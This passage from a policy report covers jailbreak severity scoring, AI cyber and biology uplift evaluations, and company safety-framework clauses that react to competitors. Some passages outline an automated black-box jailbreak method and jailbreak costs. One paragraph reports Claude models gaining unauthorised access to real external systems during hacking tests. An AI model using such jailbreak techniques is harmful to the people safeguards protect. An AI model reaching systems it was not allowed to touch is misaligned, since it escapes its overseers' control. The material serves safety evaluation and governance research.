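Anthropic makes a similar comparison when deciding what Fable 5 should do for users who have not jailbroken it. Its classifiers sort requests related to hacking into four categories:

- prohibited use, such as writing ransomware, which they are meant to block;
- high-risk dual use, such as writing exploits, which security professionals also do but which they block as well;
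- low-risk dual use, such as scanning public systems, much of which they allow;
- benign use, such as debugging, which they are meant to allow.

The search for vulnerabilities is the only activity whose category depends on what other models can do. Ransomware and exploits are prohibited even if every other model will write them. Finding a flaw is high-risk, and Fable should refuse, if other widely available models cannot easily find it. If other models or tools already can, the search is low-risk. Fable's safety margin still blocks a large fraction of these low-risk requests, though Anthropic would prefer to allow them.

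The argument for the rule is that a flaw anyone can find is of little use to an attacker, while a defender who finds it can fix it. Anthropic adds that defenders generally gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and discloses it responsibly. This is sensible but incomplete, because the rule withholds from most defenders the flaws they have no other way of finding. Anthropic regards the block on high-risk work as temporary, until it can better limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

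It is also hard to see how a classifier could apply the rule exactly, because when a user asks for a code review, nobody yet knows which flaws the code contains or which other models would find them. Anthropic says it also aims to block the very complex flaws that typically only top security experts can find. A task's difficulty may be easier to judge in advance than the performance of every rival model. This second test uses a human baseline, which does not change when a competitor releases a better model, so the two tests will diverge as models improve. Anthropic seems to prioritize the comparison with other models, since it says Fable finding any flaw that many of them can find is beneficial.

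### What counts as widely available

Anthropic wants to keep attackers from learning of the types of flaw that "no other model" can identify, and to allow the types that "many widely available models" can. Its wording doesn't cover a flaw that exactly one rival model can find. For the severity scale, Anthropic's 30 June announcement counted weaker AI models among an attacker's existing tools. The July draft refers to scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources". Neither makes clear whether a very expensive model counts, or one that only vetted customers can use.

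Models with weak safeguards are a harder problem. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, measured what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up. An attacker with $300 could reasonably regard whatever the first two models can do as available. But if scorers also treat it as available, one company's poor safeguards lower the severity ratings of jailbreaks of every other company's models. Otherwise, scorers will rate a jailbreak as serious even though an attacker could get the same output from another model for under $300.

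Even with a fixed list of models, scorers would have to decide how hard to try with each one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, points out that performance varies substantially with the prompts, the supporting software, the time allowed and the user's expertise. A rival model that fails on a plain request may succeed after a specialist works on it for an afternoon. Log4Shell avoids this problem because its baseline is either nothing or every scanner on the market, but most real cases will fall somewhere between the two.

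The best remedy is probably for the regulator to set the baseline rather than leave the choice to the scorer. An agency such as CAISI could publish a dated list of reference models and tools, along with the number of attempts and the amount of expert help to allow each one. The list would need frequent updates and people would argue over it, but they would argue before a crisis, and every developer would face the same baseline.

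### Checking the scorers

Developers currently have most of the say over how serious a reported jailbreak is. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI and has experience reporting jailbreaks, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen but dispute how serious the jailbreaks are, set their own timetables for improving safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. He adds that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks. With a shared scale, a tester and a company could at least see where they disagree.

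Resilient Cyber objects that a scale run by the companies whose models it grades will lack credibility, and would prefer to move the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation. OWASP has already drafted its own scale, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers more than jailbreaks. The article's author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in the recommendation, but the objection is sound.

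A few days before Anthropic published its draft, CNAS proposed that two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, assess the severity of jailbreaks. They would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry before assessing it. Three of CNAS's four axes roughly match Anthropic's: how dangerous the unlocked material is compared with what people can already get, how many kinds of request the technique works on, and how many people can obtain it. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak keeps working beyond a single exchange, in a long conversation or an agent's extended work. Anthropic has no separate axis for depth, though it matters for hacking, where an attack can take many steps.

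Testing variants would also correct a weakness in the CJS scale. If weaker models can reproduce the outputs in a report, as they could with Amazon's report, the capability gain is about zero, and scoring stops before anyone checks what else the technique might make the model do. A regulator should accept a capability gain of zero only after testers have tried harder tasks.

The discoverability score needs similar care, because somebody else may independently find a confidential technique that scored 0. In February 2026 the UK institute developed an automated attack method that needs only a model's responses, not its weights. It adds random distortion to a batch of forbidden prompts until some get through, then uses the success rate to guide improvements to the attack text while gradually removing the distortion. Attackers with such a tool may be able to find a confidential technique without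 a leak.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a CVSS-style system for grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. The proposal makes it less likely that each developer will end up with its own scale, but it doesn't answer the objection about independence, because the Forum's members are the companies whose models the scale would grade.

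CVSS shows what can go wrong when officials turn a severity score into a rule. For years, US federal agencies used it to set deadlines for fixing software flaws. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random, because the score does not account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those mandates with a decision procedure that considers such facts. The CJS scale has a similar gap, because none of its four axes covers what the model is connected to. The same jailbreak is far more serious in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

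### Small findings and missing dangers

Scorers rate jailbreaks one at a time, and a model may have dozens. If each level is five times as serious as the one below (the multiple is invented), 25 CJS-1 jailbreaks are together as serious as one CJS-3. Anthropic lets scorers raise a jailbreak's level when it combines with other open findings to make something materially worse, which covers an attacker who uses one jailbreak to find a flaw and another to exploit it. This rule fits less well when the jailbreaks are unrelated and the attacker just has more to choose from. Ten narrow techniques that each work on a different kind of flaw help an attacker about as much as one broad technique, but each would score low on breadth. To account for this, a regulator could also score the model's open jailbreaks as a set.

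The scale covers only hacking. A jailbreak that produced instructions for growing a dangerous virus would need a different rubric, since the baseline would be textbooks, laboratory skills and access to materials. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a wider scale, based on how the US government classifies nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. US agencies would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, along with the safeguards each level requires. This scale would grade the AI model itself, which is closer to what a regulator needs before a launch. A CJS level describes only one way past the safeguards, and a model with no known jailbreaks may not have been tested thoroughly.

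The scale also cannot measure harm that a model causes without a jailbreak. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests, so there was no bypass for the scale to grade.

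## Measuring what a model adds: Mythos Preview and a biology trial

Finding out whether a danger is specific to one model requires giving that model and the alternatives the same tasks and comparing the results. Two sets of results published in 2026 show how much the details of such comparisons matter. Several organisations compared the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, with those of other models. In a separate trial, people with almost no laboratory experience attempted biology tasks with or without help from language models.

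### How Mythos Preview compared with earlier models

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to the partners in Project Glasswing. The model's skill at writing exploits worried the company most. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla has since repaired. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model produced 181 working exploits.

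The same team ran the models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third step, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unrepaired, so the company described only a few and published cryptographic fingerprints of documents it promised to release later.

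Better evidence came in May from two benchmarks built mainly by university researchers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. In ExploitBench, every model received the same 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome, the same supporting software and at most 300 turns. Mythos Preview gained full control using 21 of the flaws. No other model gained full control under those conditions, though one did so with two flaws when it used proprietary software. In ExploitGym, each model had two hours for each of 898 known flaws, with standard protections switched off. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, but the ExploitBench researchers checked its results and transcripts.

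The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which does not sell models, ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any exercise at that level. AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, and it did so in three of its ten attempts.

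| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws, several hundred attempts | 181 | 2 |
| Complete control of a program, about 7,000 entry points | 10 | 0 |
| ExploitBench: full control, 41 flaws | 21 | 0 |
| ExploitGym: successful exploits, 898 flaws | 157 | 15 |
| Simulated network attack: completed attempts | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Simulated network attack: average steps out of 32 | 22 | 16 |

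AISI's network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. The scores also depend on how many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) the tester allows. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

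Test results also depend on the version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved one in three of ten. Differences between versions help explain why some people thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that some testers had used an early version, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Other comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference between them.

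Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and put the partners' version about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (range 1 to 5). So the model added something in April, but other developers would probably catch up fairly soon. Cheng and colleagues predicted that models of this level would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Open-weight models may take longer. AISI found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro comparable on hacking tasks to a Claude model released five months earlier, but warned that this gap does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview's jump.

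### Recognising a flaw and finding one

Soon after the April announcement, the security company AISLE appeared to show that much cheaper models could do the same work. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company gave eight small or inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one model that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only one of the eight worked out the whole chain of reasoning behind a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD.

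AISLE had isolated the relevant function in advance and explained which of its inputs came from the network. Mythos Preview had started with a whole program and was essentially asked to find a vulnerability in it. Anthropic's software had the model rank the program's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, then started separate copies of the model, each able to run the program, on the highest-ranked files. Finding where to look is a large part of an attacker's work, and a model that recognises a flaw when shown 20 lines of code may never examine those lines in a program with hundreds of thousands.

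Fort replies that any well-designed system narrows the search before using a model to reach a verdict, so the choice of model matters less than the software and expertise around it. AISLE's own system, which uses models from several developers, has found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws. This is good evidence that serious discoveries don't require Mythos Preview, but it doesn't show that the small models in the test could have made them. AISLE also has a commercial interest in the view that the surrounding system matters most.

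The record from real software is also mixed. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so some of the rise may be due to people searching harder. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget is unclear. Whether the danger is specific to the model therefore depends on which of the two skills the regulator is asking about.

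### False alarms, cost and tools

After Fort's article appeared, a reader gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models three times each on both versions. The models caught the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but they also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the faulty code.

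An invented example shows how false alarms affect a search. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 contain a serious flaw. A cheap model flags all 10, but also flags two-thirds of the sound functions, which makes 6,660 false alarms. If a specialist needs 15 minutes to check each report, checking them all takes her nearly 1,700 hours. A second model finds only seven of the flaws but flags just 1% of the sound functions, so she can check its 107 reports in about 27 hours. A comparison that counted only the flaws each model caught would wrongly rank the first model above the second. The two-thirds figure comes from a single repaired function, so the rate in a real program could be very different.

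Tools can do much of the checking. Software can run a program on a suspicious input and detect whether the input corrupts the computer's memory. Carlini and colleagues used this kind of check on flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, and all 112 they sent to Mozilla were real. A small model with the same tools might also discard most of its false alarms. AISLE gave its models no tools and did not let them run code, so its test may understate what they could do in a full system. It also gave them hints and isolated code, which overstates what they could do alone.

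Price per token is a poor guide to cost for similar reasons. The run in which Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Anthropic made about 1,000 runs for under $20,000 in total, and they also turned up several dozen other flaws. A fair comparison would give each model the same $20,000, the same tools and the same program to search, take the cost of human checking out of that budget, and count the confirmed flaws. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison between Mythos Preview and the small models.

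### Novices in a laboratory

A model can carry out a network attack by itself, but laboratory work still needs a person, so researchers have to measure uplift, meaning how much the model improves that person's performance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which the research organisation Active Site ran with several partners. The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

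The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Those in the first group could choose among current models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together imitate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

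The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), as did five with the internet alone (6.6%). The success rate with models was therefore 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This means the data are reasonably compatible with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

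The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other measures suggest some benefit. People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks and were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models most likely gave a modest benefit, but they may have given none.

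The baseline was the internet without AI, so the trial estimates the combined effect of the three companies' models. It can't show whether any one of them added something to the other two. A regulator deciding on a single new release would need to know what that model adds to existing ones.

### How far the trial applies to newer models

The newest model in the trial came out in August 2025, so by December 2026 all the models were at least 15 months old. Whether their age matters depends on why they helped so little. One possible reason is that laboratory work requires practical skill that text cannot convey, in which case better models would not help much more. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation.

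Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found another cause. One task required people to choose the right materials and method, using reasoning that a good model should be able to do. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language model group as having requested the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage could be as high as 41%. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so the higher figure probably overstates how well novices in general would do. Still, bad advice was clearly part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

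Models' advice has improved but is not yet reliable. On *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning for a common kind of laboratory work, the best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6%. It failed to solve 14 of the 50 protocol-writing tasks even with ten attempts at each. But Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 trial didn't test that kind of user or model, so regulators shouldn't treat it as evidence that a model released today is safe.

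*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also used mid-2025 models and the same internet baseline, but tested people on computer-based biology tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The laboratory trial found no clear effect, which is a reason not to use quiz scores as a measure of what people could actually make.

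### Why "no difference found" does not mean "no difference"

A developer could accurately cite a trial like Active Site's as finding no significant difference, but that would not show that the difference is small. The usual statistical test assumes no difference and rejects that assumption only if the data are strongly inconsistent with it. A small or noisy trial will rarely produce such data, even if a difference exists.

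In a hypothetical trial, a regulator tests whether a new model helps novices more than an existing one. Fifty novices use the existing model and 10 succeed (20%). Another 50 use the new model and 14 succeed (28%). The difference is 8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +25. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. It also includes +20 points, which would mean the new model doubles the success rate.

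To show that the models are similar, the regulator must decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the data rule it out. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. If the margin is 5 points, the whole interval must lie below +5. Only the upper end matters here, because nobody would block a model for helping attackers less. The invented trial fails because its interval reaches +25. This doesn't mean the model is dangerous, only that the developer has not shown it is no worse than the existing one.

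Passing would require a much larger trial. If both models truly gave a 20% success rate, the regulator would need about 1,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point increase. With a 20-point margin, 63 people in each group would be enough, but that margin would allow the success rate to double.

The choice of test also changes the developer's incentives. A small, careless trial helps the developer if finding no significant difference is enough for approval, but works against the developer if approval requires ruling out a stated margin.

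The same arithmetic applies to models working alone. Mythos Preview completed AISI's network attack in three of ten attempts and Opus 4.6 in none. If the two models were equally good, all three successes would still have gone to Mythos Preview by chance about one time in ten. The average number of steps completed and the much larger benchmarks are stronger evidence of a difference. It is just as easy to miss a real capability, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time will fail every attempt in about one of every 18 ten-attempt tests. Model attempts are easier to repeat than eight weeks of laboratory work, so there is less excuse for small samples.

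Regulators have to choose the margin themselves, because statistics cannot determine it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers one starting point. Its forecasters thought that if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A regulator could decide how much additional harm it would accept, then use forecasts like these to estimate the uplift that would produce it. Those forecasts are opinions about an event with little history, so the margin should be stricter than they imply.

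### A comparison that a regulator could run

The first step is to choose the tasks, because tasks that are too easy or too hard won't show a difference between models. Active Site's core tasks were so hard that few people in either group finished them, while Anthropic's June test of the outputs in the Amazon report was so easy that a small model passed. A regulator could pilot the tasks and keep those on which the best existing model succeeds perhaps a fifth to a half of the time. The tasks should cover the whole job, including searching for a flaw or choosing materials, and should be new, so that the answers aren't in any model's training data.

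Every trial should include the exact version due for release, the strongest models already available and a group with no AI. Every trial should also include the same older model, so that the regulator can detect risk creep.

Equal effort is harder to arrange. ExploitBench used identical supporting software for all models, whereas ExploitGym used the software that each developer recommends. Identical software may suit one model better than another, while results with recommended software reflect the quality of the tools as well as the model. Running both versions would be sensible, with the same budget, number of attempts and days of expert tuning for each model. An independent team should do the tuning, because a developer seeking approval has a reason to tune its rivals' models more carefully than its own.

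The testers should then run each model with its safeguards on and off. These invented success rates show why:

| Model | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 60% | 5% |
| Existing rival | 40% | 30% |

With its safeguards working, the new model helps an attacker less than the rival he can already use. If he breaks them, his chance of success rises from 30% to 60%. The case for release therefore depends on the safeguards, and the regulator needs to know how much skill and money it takes to get past them. For an open-weight release, the first column applies to the new model.

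The results will also differ by user. Novices may fail to notice wrong advice that an expert would discard, and the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study often did worse with the models than the models could do alone. In hacking, by contrast, Anthropic says that engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit and had a working one by the next morning. A regulator should test novices, people with some training and experts separately, since an average could hide a large effect on one group. It should also test each model alone wherever the task allows.

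Trials that compare models directly are feasible. In a pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight. In a virology planning trial that Anthropic ran for Mythos Preview, plans averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5 (*Section 2*). Opus 4.5 appears to have done better than its successor, which suggests that differences of about one failure may be noise.

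Time is the main practical obstacle. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, and four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), proposes running large human trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run before each launch. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but most of the costs were fixed, so adding another model for participants to use would be fairly straightforward. Comparing models directly would also require recruiting a separate group for each one. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. Developers can't do that for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the trial of such a model near the frontier would have to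 come before its release.

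## Company rules that relax when a competitor has released a similar model

Several AI companies have published policies that let them relax their safeguards if a comparison of this kind finds that a rival's model is as dangerous as their own new one and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research non-profit in London, examined the thirteen safety frameworks that developers had published by October 2025. At least six refer, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Most of these companies have since revised or supplemented their clauses, though not all in the same direction.

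### What the clauses allow

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

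That clause is no longer in force, because Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy set strict future safeguards, which Anthropic could relax if rivals were laxer. Anthropic now starts from a lower level and promises stricter safeguards only if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead. It also dropped its commitment to pause when it could not keep risk acceptable, though it kept all the safeguards it already had.

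Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors, such as maintaining its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it recommends to the whole industry. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, but proceeds partly because its own contribution to that risk is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive cannot approve the risk report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors.

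Anthropic also promises to delay a model in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has not matched them. Both promises cover only models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The policy has no threshold for hacking, so Mythos 5's hacking skills would not have triggered either promise.

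OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has the most explicit clause. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a model with High or Critical capability (the two levels that call for special protection) without comparable safeguards. It must judge that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

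Under a separate provision with none of these conditions, OpenAI's internal review group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary launch are sufficient. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore help an OpenAI model pass review without OpenAI announcing anything.

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could no longer rule out Critical hacking capability in an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI was still applying the framework, and it responded by tightening security and pausing internal work that did not meet the new requirements.

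In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, still lets reviewers consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models when deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. The provision does not require Google to announce that it has relied on the comparison.

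Google defines the capability levels that trigger special review by comparing the model with a world without generative AI. A rival's release therefore cannot keep a Google model out of review, but it can make the model easier to approve. This is better than letting rivals' releases affect both whether a model is reviewed and whether it is approved, because Google must at least examine the danger before deciding that someone else's model makes it unimportant.

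Meta has changed its test the most. Under its 2025 framework, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this meant that a model with an equally capable and accessible rival could never be critical, because an attacker could use the rival. In April 2026, Meta announced a new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The new test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. Two similar models can both do that, so a model can now meet the test even if a similar one exists.

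Meta still compares each model with a "reference class" of similar models, including those from other companies. It uses the comparison to anticipate risks and choose tests, and promises to publish the results for the whole class. Microsoft and Amazon were less specific in 2025. Microsoft considered what a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon referred to publicly available research and "existing tools", which might or might not include rival models.

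### Why a company might look at its rivals

If every attacker could get the same help from another company's model, a filter like the one added to Fable 5 would inconvenience honest users without stopping any attacks. The company could make better use of the money spent on the filter by guarding against a danger that its rivals' models do not already pose.

Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote in July that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if a developer at the frontier does enough good there to outweigh the risk it adds. Every company can believe this about itself, so a regulator should ask for evidence.

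Strict unilateral promises can also make companies less candid. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to acknowledge that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. If Anthropic had kept the promise and its escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They conclude that openly dropping the pause commitment was better than keeping one that Anthropic would not honour, but they worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding the reporting duties that Anthropic did.

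Williams and colleagues object that no airline could persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. The comparison works well for accidents, because a careful airline protects its own passengers however badly its competitors fly, just as a careful AI company protects its own users from dangerous medical advice. It works less well for deliberate misuse, because an attacker turned away by one company can go to another and harm the same victim. The case for relaxing rules in response to a competitor's release is therefore strongest for misuse, and even there a company would have to establish three things.

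### What the company would have to establish

First, the company must show that the rival's model has the dangerous capability. This is difficult even for a company's own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger safeguards because it could not tell whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. For a rival's model, a company may have little more than published test results, which the rival may have exaggerated or obtained by different methods. The company can also test the rival's product, but usually only with the safeguards switched on. Companies could get better evidence by cooperating, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already evaluated each other's models.

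A company that is unsure what its own model can do should assume the worst, but it should require proof of a rival model's capabilities before relaxing its safeguards in response. For example, if OpenAI cannot rule out Critical capability in Astra, it is sensible for OpenAI to protect Astra as if the model had that capability. But a competitor should not relax its own safeguards because of Astra without proof that Astra has it.

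The company must also show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Testing how often the rival's model refuses dangerous requests reveals only some of those safeguards. The rival may monitor accounts, ban suspicious users or limit access in ways that outsiders can't see, and it has good reasons to keep such measures secret. Two companies may also achieve equal protection by different methods. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to jailbreak each model are useful evidence, but they don't show how soon the developer would notice the attacker and close their account.

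Williams and colleagues point out that companies lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards. Companies also have an incentive to underestimate a rival's. OpenAI requires itself to stay more protective than its rival, but a company can meet that requirement after weakening its safeguards a great deal. If attackers needed $100,000 to break one company's safeguards and $300 to break a rival's, the first company could weaken its safeguards until breaking them took only $400 and still be more protective.

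Finally, the company has to show that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk, which requires deciding what "meaningfully" means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The criteria set a high standard, and a low score for a written framework doesn't prove that the company manages risk badly. But without a stated limit, nobody outside the company can tell whether an increase is small enough, or whether the company has become more permissive since its last release.

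### How relaxing safeguards can add risk

Matching a rival's safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers already know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

Many attackers do not know which models will help them. Suppose 100 criminals want help with an attack and two models are capable of providing it, but only 60 of the criminals know that the less famous model will. The other 40 try the more famous model, which refuses. If its developer relaxes its safeguards to match the competitor's, all 100 can get help. Switching models may also take effort, especially if the alternative is an open-weight model that needs expensive hardware. A regulator would have to find out which models attackers use, because testing the models' capabilities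 would not show this.

Two models can be much more dangerous together than either is alone. Suppose an attack requires finding a flaw and then exploiting it, and success at one stage does not affect the chance of success at the other. These figures are invented:

| Models available to the attacker | Chance of finding the flaw | Chance of exploiting it | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
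| Model A only | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Model B only | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Both models | 90% | 90% | 81% |

Model B is already available without safeguards, and Model A's developer correctly judges the two equally dangerous. If the developer therefore drops Model A's safeguards, an attacker's chance of success rises from 18% to 81%. Testing each model alone would miss this increase, so anyone relying on a competitor clause would also need to test the models in combination.

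The number of accidents rises with the number of people using the models. If a poorly protected chatbot gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in 100,000, it will harm about ten people in a million. A second chatbot with the same fault and another million users would bring the total to 20. The total stays at ten only if the second company takes all its users from the first. A company that expects its launch to attract new users therefore can't justify accepting a fault by pointing to a rival's model that has the same one.

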